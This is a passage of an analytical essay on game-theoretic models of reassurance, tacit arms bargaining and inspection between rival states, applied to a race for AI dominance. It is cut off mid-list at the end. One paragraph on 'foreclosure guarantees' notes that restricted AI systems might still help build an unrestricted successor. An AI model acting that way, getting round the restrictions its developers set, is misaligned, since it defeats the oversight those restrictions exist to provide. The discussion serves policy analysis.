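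2. The rival sees *m* and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game.
3. If there is no war, the rising state becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its dominance.

A trustworthy state gains nothing from exploitation, while an untrustworthy one gains *V*. War costs each side *c*. The rival would lose more than *c* from exploitation, so it prefers war if it is sure that exploitation is coming. An untrustworthy rising state has these payoffs:

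| Kind of cost | The rival starts a war | It exploits its dominance | It holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Tied hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

For a trustworthy state, *V* is zero and everything else is the same.

Suppose that *V* is 10 and *c* is 4, and that the rival will attack unless the rising state sinks a cost *m*. An untrustworthy state that pays can wait and then exploit its dominance, which gives it 10 − *m*. If it does not pay, it gets −4 from the war, so it will pay up to 14. A trustworthy state gets −*m* if it pays and −4 if it does not, so it will pay at most 4. An untrustworthy state will therefore copy every sunk cost that a trustworthy one would accept, and the rival learns nothing. Demanding a larger payment makes matters worse, because the trustworthy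 state is the first to refuse. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

This is the opposite of Kydd's result, which depends on an untrustworthy player losing more from restraint than a trustworthy one. In Patell and Guest's games, both types lose the same *m*, and the untrustworthy type has more to gain from avoiding a war. Quek's participants and the Israeli legislators took sunk costs seriously when judging threats. A rival that judged reassurance the same way would rely on a signal that either type would send.

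With tied hands, the state loses *m* only if it breaks its promise. With a reducible cost, it also loses *m* if the rival starts a war. In both games, a state that has become dominant can avoid the loss by keeping its promise. An untrustworthy state therefore compares *V* − *m* with 0, and it keeps the promise if

*m* ≥ *V*.

In the example, a penalty of 8 would still leave it with a gain of 2 from exploitation, but a penalty of 12 would leave it with a loss of 2. If the condition holds, the rival is safe from both types and does not need to trust the rising state. The rival also learns nothing about which type it faces, because both types accept the penalty to avoid a war.

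Patell and Guest found one variation in which states do reveal their types. An untrustworthy state may fear that the rival will catch up if it doesn't use its dominance. If the state considers this at least as bad as a war now, and the penalty is at least *V* + *c*, or 14 in the example, it will refuse to make the promise. Only trustworthy states then make the promise, but the rival goes to war with every untrustworthy state.

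### When the promise comes due

The penalty for breaking a promise has to match the value of dominance even after the state has become dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Damage to reputation, the most familiar penalty, is probably too weak to solve it. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by withholding cooperation later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed it.

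Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow, a reducible cost in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. Money would be a poor asset because it would matter less to the state as its economy grew. Suppose a deposit is worth 12 when the state makes it, and AI then makes the state's economy five times as large. If the state values the deposit by its share of the economy, the deposit is worth only 2.4 by the time the state must keep its promise, less than the 10 it could gain by exploitation. Patell and Guest suggest using assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or a deposit that grows with the economy.

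An escrow also needs a return date, and an untrustworthy state could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. To avoid this, the United States could keep many AI chips indefinitely in a country it did not control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. A dominant state might still take the chips back by force. The host would have to be ready to destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

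More ambitiously, a government could try to make exploitation impossible. It might build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. A rival that believed in such "foreclosure guarantees" would have no reason to fear exploitation. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a restricted system might still help invent weapons or build a successor without the restrictions. The rival would also need inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret, unrestricted system.

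A change of government could undo a promise as well. In what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, a trustworthy state becomes untrustworthy with probability *p* before it gains dominance. If the rival would lose *V*<sub>B</sub> from exploitation, it prefers waiting to war only while

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>.

If *c* is 4 and *V*<sub>B</sub> is 20, the rival will tolerate a 20% chance of such a change. If it values its survival at 100, it will tolerate only 4%.

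This calculation assumes that the changed government would break the promise. But a penalty of at least *V* restrains untrustworthy states too, so a switch between the model's two types should not lead a state to break it. The danger comes from a later government that values dominance more, or cares about the penalty less, than anyone expected. For example, if the penalty is 12, a government that values exploitation at 15 will break the promise.

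Elections make this a practical concern for the United States. Oxford DPIR's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* describes research by Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown, which found that American polarisation weakens foreign confidence in the country's commitments whichever party is in power. The research covers promises to protect allies, including nuclear guarantees. A promise to spare a rival would have to survive the same changes of government, and would probably have fewer supporters at home.

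### War without hidden intentions

In Patell and Guest's games, a rival has nothing to fear if it knows that the rising state is trustworthy and will stay so. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. A state that has grown stronger can demand a larger share of whatever is in dispute, and it cannot commit beforehand not to.

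Suppose two states divide a territory that yields 1 in each of two periods. A war destroys a fifth of the yield, and the winner keeps the rest in both periods. The declining state would win a war nine times in ten in the first period, but only one time in ten in the second.

- If the declining state fights today, it gets 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44, on average.
- If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second, the risen state could get 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, by fighting and will accept no less. This leaves the declining state with 0.28, for a total of at most 1.28.

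The declining state therefore attacks. If its chance of winning fell only to one half, it could keep 0.6 in the second period, and peace would be worth up to 1.6.

Both sides would prefer some agreements to this war. For example, the declining state could take everything in the first period and half in the second. It would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the rising state would get 0.5 instead of 0.16. But in the second period, the risen state could gain 0.22 by breaking the agreement and fighting. A penalty of more than 0.22 for breaking it would prevent the war, but proof of good intentions would not, because even a state with ordinary ambitions would gain by fighting.

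Powell also argues that learning about a rival can lead to war. In the 1930s Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It went to war after becoming increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

### Doubt about dominance, and the cost of waiting

Patell and Guest treat the case where dominance is certain as the hardest. In practice, a rival may doubt that AI can make any state dominant, that the United States will become dominant, or that it would use its dominance to destroy others. Suppose that a rival will start a war only if the risk of exploitation is above 20%, as in the earlier example, and that it sees a 75% chance that a dominant United States would exploit it.

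| Chance that the United States becomes dominant | Risk of exploitation | Level to which reassurance must lower the 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 20% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% | 19% | No reduction needed |

Measures far too weak in the first row might be enough in the second. The rival may also expect American dominance to be temporary. If so, a promise has to hold only until the rival catches up.

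Uncertainty helps by making the rival less afraid, but it does not make sunk costs informative. If the rising state has a 40% chance of dominance, an untrustworthy one will accept a sunk cost of up to 8, rather than 14, to avoid a war, which is still twice as much as a trustworthy one would accept. Uncertainty helps less when the rival has more to lose. If the rival would lose 100 from exploitation instead of 20, it tolerates a risk of only 4%, and in the second row reassurance would have to lower the 75% to 10%. A technical breakthrough could also quickly remove much of the uncertainty, and a rival that had been content to wait might then attack.

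In Patell and Guest's model, an untrustworthy state gives up nothing by behaving well until it is dominant. A real one might have to pass up a chance to seize territory or coerce a neighbour. Let *g* be what it would gain by taking that chance now, and suppose a trustworthy state has no wish to take it. If the untrustworthy state acts, the rival recognises its type and attacks. The untrustworthy state will still act if *g* is at least *c* plus the value it now places on future dominance. With *c* at 4, a state that values future dominance at the full 10 reveals its type only if *g* is at least 14, while an impatient state that values it at 2 does so if *g* is at least 6.

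Kyle Haynes, who tested Kydd's game with Brandon Yoder, published a model of this kind of patience in 2019. As Quek summarises it, the credibility of reassurance depends partly on the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's time horizon. In the calculation above, good conduct is convincing only if it comes from a state that would have lost a lot by waiting, so a rival that cannot judge the state's patience cannot tell how much weight to give its good conduct.

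Haynes and Yoder also modelled reassurance when both sides are unsure of each other. This mutual uncertainty can make good conduct more informative. If an untrustworthy state sees an even chance that its rival will attack regardless of how it behaves, good behaviour is worth only half as much to it, and the gain *g* needed to make the impatient state reveal itself falls from 6 to 3. Reassurance can therefore survive some shifts in power, depending on their size. If the state values future dominance at 200 instead of 2, it will reveal itself only for a gain of at least 102, and few opportunities in ordinary politics would offer that much.

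### Reassurance through domestic choices

Rivals can also learn about a state from how it governs at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argued that leaders' domestic choices may affect their international reputations as much as their past foreign policy does. Roseanne McManus and her coauthors later extended the argument to trust between rivals. According to Penn State's summary, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions because they give rivals information about a state's intentions without exposing the state to exploitation.

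The advantage is clear in Kydd's game, where at a trust of 5% the first round had to be worth between 0.10 and 0.11 of the second. Suppose a domestic reform whose value does not depend on the rival replaces the first round. A trustworthy government likes the reform and adopts it however little it trusts anyone. An untrustworthy government dislikes the reform and would adopt it only to win the rival's trust, which is worth 0.10 to it at this level of trust. Any reform that would cause it a loss greater than 0.10 therefore separates the types. That loss has no upper limit, so the rivals no longer have to find a step whose size falls within a narrow range.

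This may explain some of the trust that preceded the INF Treaty. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, a year before he signed the treaty, and was also loosening controls on speech and the economy. The West could do little to exploit these changes, so he could make them while he still distrusted Reagan.

A reform is evidence of a government's foreign aims only to the extent that the two are correlated. Suppose that 80% of trustworthy governments would adopt a certain reform, but so would 40% of untrustworthy ones. Observing the reform would then raise a rival's trust from 25% to 40%. The prospect of dominance weakens the signal further. With *V* at 10 and *c* at 4, as in the illustration above, an untrustworthy state would accept any reform that reduced its payoff by less than 14 if the reform averted a war.

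AI regulation might seem well suited to this kind of reassurance, because rivals watch American companies as well as the American government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. To reassure a rival in this way, a law's value must depend little on what the rival does, and a government bent on dominance must dislike the law more than a trustworthy one would. Few AI laws are likely to meet both conditions:

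| Domestic measure | Does its value depend on the rival? | Would a government bent on dominance object? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules to protect children from harmful chatbots | Hardly | No |
| Safety tests before a system's release | Partly, since delay matters more if the rival is close behind | Not much, since it also needs reliable systems |
| A cap on the computing power used for training | Heavily | Yes |
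| Limits on the government's own use of AI for attack | Partly, since they may slow its response to an attack | Yes |

A cap on training would be the most informative of these laws, but a country that adopted one would fall behind if its rival did not follow. Such a cap is arms restraint enacted as domestic law, so the narrow range in Kydd's game applies here too. Safety tests are less risky to adopt but reveal less. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting AI systems to follow their developers' specifications. Companies and governments want this research anyway, so funding it is weak evidence of restraint.

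Limits on the government's own use of AI come closest to meeting both conditions. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, or strengthen its oversight of secret weapons programmes. A president who did not want to strike first would lose little by this. The wording would matter a great deal, however. A 2014 bill that Congress did not pass covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

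Such a law could also alarm rivals, who might conclude that the United States expected to have new weapons soon. Because a later Congress could repeal the law, rivals would learn more from it about the government that adopted it than about the one that eventually had the weapons.

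## Restraint without an agreement: tacit bargaining

Rivals who cannot rely on each other's promises can still influence each other by what they do. A government can stop building a weapon, watch whether its rival does the same, and resume if the rival does not. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished this tacit bargaining from explicit bargaining. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define it as trying to manipulate another state's policy choices through behaviour rather than diplomatic exchanges. They count it as bargaining, not coercion, because the outcome requires some voluntary action by both sides. One of their examples is a state at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will too.

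A one-off reassuring step, as in Kydd's game, is meant to show which type a state is. Tacit bargaining can work even between two untrustworthy types, because each side makes its restraint conditional on the other's. Treaties often depend on it as well, because no court can force a great power to honour an arms treaty, and the main penalty for breaking one is the other side's response. *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) treats tacit bargaining as especially relevant to maintaining treaties.

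### Which approach suits which rival

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared three ways of slowing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. Their prospects depend on what the rival wants. Downs and Rocke note that an arms race requires only that each side prefer a mutual build-up to holding back alone. That is true in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and also in Deadlock, a game in which a player prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. The payoffs of the three games imply the following:

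| Rival's preferences | Unilateral restraint | Tacit bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Can end the race if the rival notices it and expects it to last | Can work | Can work if the rival believes what it hears |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The rival exploits it | Can work if the two meet repeatedly | Can work, but only with a threat of retaliation behind it |
| Deadlock | The rival exploits it | Fails | Fails unless the deal includes something else the rival wants |

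The two sides may also have different preferences, and an observer who sees both building arms cannot tell which row applies. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who observe conflict should suspect Deadlock before looking for a missed opportunity.

A state can also change the payoffs unilaterally, for instance by buying defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, but this may not reduce its rival's arsenal. Suppose a state builds defences that make each of its rival's missiles 10% less effective. The rival now needs more missiles for each target, which makes targets more expensive to threaten, so it may give up some targets. As Downs and colleagues point out, whether it ends up with more missiles or fewer depends on how sensitive it is to the price. If it gives up about 5% of its targets, it will have about 5% more missiles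 than before, but if it gives up about 15%, it will have about 5% fewer.

### Four ways to misjudge a rival's conduct

Tacit bargaining works only if each side can tell what the other has done and why. Downs and colleagues name four sources of uncertainty that interfere with this:

- **Strategic misrepresentation.** A state deliberately gives a false impression of its forces or aims.
- **Imperfect intelligence.** A state cannot see everything its rival builds or dismantles.
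- **Problems of interpretation.** A state sees what its rival did but misunderstands it. Oye gives the example of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would violate its terms.
- **Problems of control.** A government cannot get its own organisations to do what it has decided. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist the cancellation of a weapon, even when it is a response to a rival's restraint.

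Downs and colleagues took their historical examples from arms races that did not end in war. They cite a list by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, which includes the rivalries between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866 and between Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902. Such cases can show how restraint came about, but not how often attempts at it fail, because the selection leaves out the worst failures. The boundary of the list is also debatable, because it includes the naval race between Britain and Germany, dated 1898 to 1912, and the two countries were at war two years later.

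### The size of a first concession

One state has to hold back first, and Downs and Rocke used a computer simulation to study how large that first concession should be. Each state starts by building at the rate that is individually best for it. One then builds less, and the other follows one of three rules. A reciprocal rival copies the first state's last move, a cautious rival answers a concession with a smaller one, and an unconditional rival continues as before.

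Suppose that both states have been adding 8 missiles a year, and that the first cuts its additions to 4 and keeps them there. The numbers are illustrative, but the rules are Downs and Rocke's:

| Rival's rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Rival's lead after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Unconditional | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

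If the first state had cut its additions by 1 missile instead of 4, the rival's lead would be a quarter as large in every row, but the first state would also learn much less. The three rivals would build 7, 7.5 and 8 missiles in the second year, and the state could not distinguish them if its intelligence estimates could be wrong by 1 in either direction. To distinguish a cautious rival from an unconditional one after a single reply, it would have to cut its additions by more than half.

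The first state also has to maintain its concession long enough for the rival to respond. Even a reciprocal rival still builds 8 in the first year of the concession. If the first state took this as a refusal and went back to 8, it would withdraw the concession before seeing the rival's response.

Downs and Rocke scored each gesture by how much it changed the first state's payoff compared with making no gesture. The best strategy depended on how likely the rival was to follow each rule, so a state must estimate those probabilities before it can choose. They also assumed that states see each other's conduct with a bias. They found that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining almost impossible, and they thought it historically naive to assume a smaller one.

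Biased estimates can undo restraint even when neither state tries to take advantage of the other. Suppose both states are reciprocal, but each overestimates the other's additions by 1 missile. The first state cuts its additions from 8 to 4. The second sees 5 and builds 5, the first sees 6 and builds 6, and after two more replies the first state is back at 8. The first state could prevent this escalation on its own by always building 2 fewer missiles than it believes its rival has built.

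Oye, drawing on Schelling and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, recommends dividing a large reduction into small steps, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating on any one of them. But small steps conflict with the need for a gesture that the rival will notice. Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for getting round this problem. The United States would temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cut would become permanent. The gesture would have been too large to overlook, and the United States would have limited its risk by keeping the initial cut short and reversible.

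### Osgood's announced steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more gradual plan, called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. A state first declares that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the rival to respond in kind. If the rival does, the state can make a larger concession next. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates to a limited extent. Announcing each concession in advance makes it easier for the rival to notice and interpret, and lets the rival check whether the state keeps its word.

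Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested Osgood's plan in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each faced an opponent programmed to follow either this plan or one of three other strategies. The first alternative was tit-for-tat, played without messages, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The second was competitive and used announcements to deceive, and the third cooperated half the time. Osgood's plan produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all the opponents cooperated every time without announcing it, and the difference disappeared towards the end of those rounds.

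The experiment supports Osgood's plan as a whole but does not show which part of it worked. The plan included announcements and tit-for-tat did not, so its advantage over tit-for-tat may have come from the announcements rather than the pattern of concessions. The participants also faced a program, which could not fear them, whereas a government that takes the first step usually fears its rival too.

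Other laboratory work suggests that the amount of retaliation matters less than one might expect. Adding tit-for-tat to Osgood's plan brought no further advantage in a game with six levels of cooperation. In another experiment, an opponent that had answered penalties with equal retaliation before making honest offers got more cooperation at first than one that had retaliated at other levels, but the effect soon faded.

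### How long the contest must last

Conditional restraint can hold between untrustworthy players if each has more to lose from future retaliation than it can gain by cheating now. In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning, a player gets 1 for mutual restraint, 2 for arming alone and 0 for mutual arming. As in Balsgaard's repeated game, the discount factor *δ* is the weight of the next period's payoffs, and both players arm for good once either finds out that the other has cheated.

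A player that always restrains itself gets 1 + *δ* + *δ*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *δ*). A player that cheats gets 2 once and nothing afterwards. Restraint is at least as good if

1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, or *δ* ≥ 1/2.

This assumes that the rival always discovers cheating after one period. Suppose that it discovers it with probability *q* in each period. The cheater then gets 2 in every period until the rival finds out, which is worth 2/(1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)). The condition becomes

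*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If *q* is 0.25, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. If players discount the future only because the contest may end, the condition means that the contest must last, on average, at least one period longer than it takes to detect cheating.

Both conditions also assume that cheating brings no lasting advantage. Oye stresses that a game counts as repeated only if today's move does not substantially change tomorrow's payoffs. He thinks this is roughly true of military budgets, but not of a surprise attack in circumstances that favour the attacker. Suppose that a cheater keeps a lead worth *w* per period after restraint collapses. The requirement then rises to

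*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*(1 − *w*)).

A lead has the same effect as poorer detection. The last two columns show how long the contest must last, on average, for restraint to hold:

| Chance of detection per period | Average periods until detection | Discount factor needed without a lasting lead | Periods needed without a lasting lead | Periods needed with a lead worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
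| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.80 | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 21 |

If the lead is worth at least 1 per period, the value of mutual restraint, no discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) makes the same point about tit-for-tat. When today's conduct changes tomorrow's bargaining power, delayed retaliation may no longer have any effect.

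### Tit-for-tat and honest mistakes

Arming forever after one violation is a strong deterrent, but it would turn a single false report into a permanent arms race. Tit-for-tat is milder because it lets a rival return to restraint. Axelrod found that tit-for-tat outperformed the alternatives when players saw each other's moves clearly and carried out their own without error, but rare mistakes are enough to change this result.

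If two tit-for-tat players have been restraining themselves and one arms by mistake, the other copies it in the next period, just as the first returns to restraint. The first then copies the second, and they take turns arming until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to restore mutual restraint or to start mutual arming, which also lasts until the next mistake.

Let each player's move go wrong with a small probability *ε*, independently of the other's. Either player's mistake can end mutual restraint, so this happens with a probability of about 2*ε* per period. Alternation leads back to mutual restraint with a probability of only *ε*, because only one of the two possible mistakes has that effect. In the long run the players therefore spend twice as much time alternating as in mutual restraint, and the same holds for mutual arming:

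| State of play | Share of time | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 25% | 1 |
| Taking turns to arm | 50% | 0.5 |
| Mutual arming | 25% | 0 |

Each player restrains itself only half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.5 instead of 1. Better intelligence does not help unless it is perfect, because if mistakes become ten times rarer, quarrels and periods of restraint both last ten times as long.

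Players can break the cycle by forgiving some hostile moves. If each player ignores one in three of its rival's hostile moves, and moves go wrong 1% of the time, both restrain themselves about 97% of the time. If each ignores only one in ten, both still restrain themselves about 92% of the time. But a rival that armed in every period would get a payoff of 2 each time it was forgiven. If players forgave half of all hostile moves, that rival would average 1, as much as it would get from mutual restraint, so players have to forgive less than half.

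Another remedy is for a player that knows it armed by mistake to accept one round of retaliation without answering it. This could help when control fails, as when an officer exceeds his orders. It does not help when the rival has misread an innocent act, because the player then sees only an unprovoked attack. The rivals in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model are in this position when they cannot tell how the other side interpreted their conduct.

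### Holding out for better terms

Based on the arithmetic so far, restraint seems easier the more both sides value the future. Fearon argues that this is only half right, because rivals also have to settle which form of restraint to adopt. For example, a freeze might favour the side ahead, while equal ceilings would favour the side behind. His model therefore has two phases. In the first, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer, and the lack of an agreement hurts both until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they settled on.

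Let *z* be the value of the deal to a state per year, *a* its yearly gain from cheating undetected, *c* its yearly loss when neither side cooperates, *r* the annual rate at which it discounts the future, and *Δ* the time its rival needs to detect cheating and respond. The state will keep to the deal if

*rΔ* ≤ ln((*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)).

Suppose *a* is 2, *c* is 1 and *r* is 10%. If a deal is worth 1 and the states share it equally, each will comply as long as the rival can respond within about 6.9 years. If one state gets a tenth of the value, it will cheat unless the rival can respond within about 4.6 years. Unequal deals are therefore harder to enforce, and a lower discount rate makes every deal easier to enforce.

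A lower discount rate also makes holding out more attractive. The better deal pays off for longer, and a year's delay matters less. If *x* and *y* are the values of the two possible deals to the first state, and the second state values them at 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*, the average delay in any equilibrium where the states do not settle at once is

(*x* − *y*)/(*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*))).

With *x* at 1, *y* at 0 and both costs at 5, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10%, two years at 5% and ten years at 1%.

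In this version, both states know each other's costs, but in another, each knows only that the other's cost of going without an agreement lies between 1 and 2. A state then holds out to show that its cost is low. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 1.5 would give in after about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 after about 17. Halving the discount rate doubles both times.

The result depends on assuming that only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that when states can propose any compromise, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement while others still predict long delays. Compromise may be especially hard for states bargaining tacitly, since each has to guess from the other's conduct what the other would accept.

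Fearon applies the model to the early Cold War. The historian Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could get, which would make the game Deadlock. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. In a June 1955 memorandum, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The memorandum is consistent with Fearon's reading, but an official who preferred the arms race could also have written it.

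Fearon also warns against judging the importance of cheating by the negotiations that took place. States have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they could not enforce, so the record of successful treaties will make enforcement look easier than it is. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect for itself and answer by resuming its own.

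### Tacit restraint in AI development

Rival AI developers, or their governments, could try to restrain each other in the same way, with each holding back as long as the others do. Suppose they review their plans every three months and expect the race to last another 18 months. If a cheater gained no lasting lead, restraint could hold as long as the others discovered secret work within 15 months on average. If the cheater kept a lead worth half as much as mutual restraint, the same speed of detection would be enough only in a race expected to last 33 months.

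These figures assume that nobody knows when the race will end. Oye notes that if players know which round is the last, each will cheat in it, since no retaliation can follow. Each will then cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. He considers this a minor problem in international relations, where governments rarely know which of their dealings will be the last. AI developers might know which round is the last if they could recognise the final step before a decisive lead. Each would then want to resume work just before that step, and its rivals would want to resume earlier still.

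It is uncertain how long a lead in AI would last. If each new AI system gives its developer an advantage that others can match within months, AI development resembles the military budgets in Oye's example, and the threat to resume work remains effective. If a lead lets a developer speed up its research until others cannot catch up, development is closer to a surprise attack. Developers who disagree about which case is true will also disagree about whether retaliation could deter anyone.

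Restraint in AI is also hard to see. A company that has stopped training more capable systems may look from outside much like one that is training them and delaying their release. Osgood's method would help only if the announced steps were specific and checkable. Rivals might be able to confirm that a company had shut down a large data centre, but not that its researchers had stopped looking for better algorithms. Slow detection would also weaken the threat of retaliation.

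With more than two developers, retaliation is harder to target. If one of four secretly resumes work, the other three can punish it only by resuming too, which also hurts those that had held back. Oye warns that in such cases, conditional restraint may spread violations instead of containing them.

One advantage of a short race is that developers would have less reason to hold out for better terms. The leading developer might want everyone to stop at once, while the others would rather stop after they had caught up. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will not last long, because they expect to spend less time under whatever terms they reach.

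## Hidden capabilities and the effects of inspection

A rival's strength is easier to check than its intentions, because inspectors can count missiles, visit factories and read a laboratory's records. The models only partly support the expectation that rivals who distrust each other will routinely inspect each other. An inspector may learn things that would help it attack, and a state may arm because it expects inspection. In a race to develop a dangerous technology, knowing a rival's strength can also lead both sides to take more risks.

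### Enough access to catch cheating

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) reject the usual explanation that states refuse to limit their arms because they fear secret cheating. A state that intends to comply can admit inspectors, and if the monitoring is good enough, its rival does not need to trust it. This leaves open why states so often refuse such monitoring.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. One of them may arm, and the other monitors it.

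1. The monitoring state either offers a division or takes costly action, such as war or a build-up of its own.
2. The other state opens itself to inspectors or stays closed, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it may secretly invest in arms at a cost of *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *λ*, and success is visible to everyone.
4. If the investment has not succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the state is open.

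Under an arms control deal, the second state does not invest and receives a better division in return. The deal has to meet two conditions. The first is transparency, which requires that

*δ*(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, *G* is what a cheater would gain from new weapons compared with being punished, and *δ* is the discount factor. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose when its cheating is discovered, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

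The second condition is security, because inspectors see more than they came to check, and what they learn may make an attack more attractive to the monitoring state. The inspected state can protect itself by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A deal must give the monitoring state at least as much as it could get by attacking, and the inspected state at least as much as it could get by arming. If inspection makes attacking too profitable, no deal can satisfy both.

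Some illustrative numbers show how the conditions can conflict. Let *δ* be 0.9, so that all present and future divisions are worth 10 together. War is worth 5 to the monitoring state and 3 to the other, while a newly armed state could secure 8. Investing costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. The monitoring state's own intelligence has a 10% chance of detecting an investment in each period. Every further 10 percentage points require access that shifts some of the value of war from the inspected state to the inspector:

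| Shift in the value of war per 10 points | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Highest chance that is still safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 43% | 47% | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 0.4 | 51% | 38% | No |

The required chance of detection rises down the table because an exposed state has more to gain from arming. In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also tempt the inspector to attack, so no level of monitoring works. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

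Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the office that guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003.

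Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could track them. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on either would have required inspectors. British officials feared that inspectors would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

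During the Cold War, American INF Treaty negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented. The INF Treaty also has competing explanations. Wheeler, Baker and Considine credit Gorbachev's trust in Reagan for his acceptance of strict verification, while according to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had concluded that their military's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. Either change would have made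 inspection look safer, and the two may have occurred together.

### Refusing inspection instead of arming

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspection is part of a deal that rewards the inspected state. Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) studies inspection without such a deal. In their model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The big power may be a dove, a hawk, or an opportunist. A dove never attacks, a hawk attacks even an armed rival, and an opportunist attacks if it knows that the small power is unarmed.

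Suppose that 40% of big powers are doves, 40% are opportunists and 20% are hawks. An attack lowers the small power's payoff by 10 if it is unarmed and by 6 if it is armed. Trying to acquire weapons lowers its payoff by 1 and succeeds half the time.

- If inspectors reveal whether the small power is armed, weapons deter the opportunists. The chance of an attack falls from 60% to 20%, and the expected loss from 6 to 1.2. A one-in-two chance of saving 4.8 is worth 2.4, so the small power invests.
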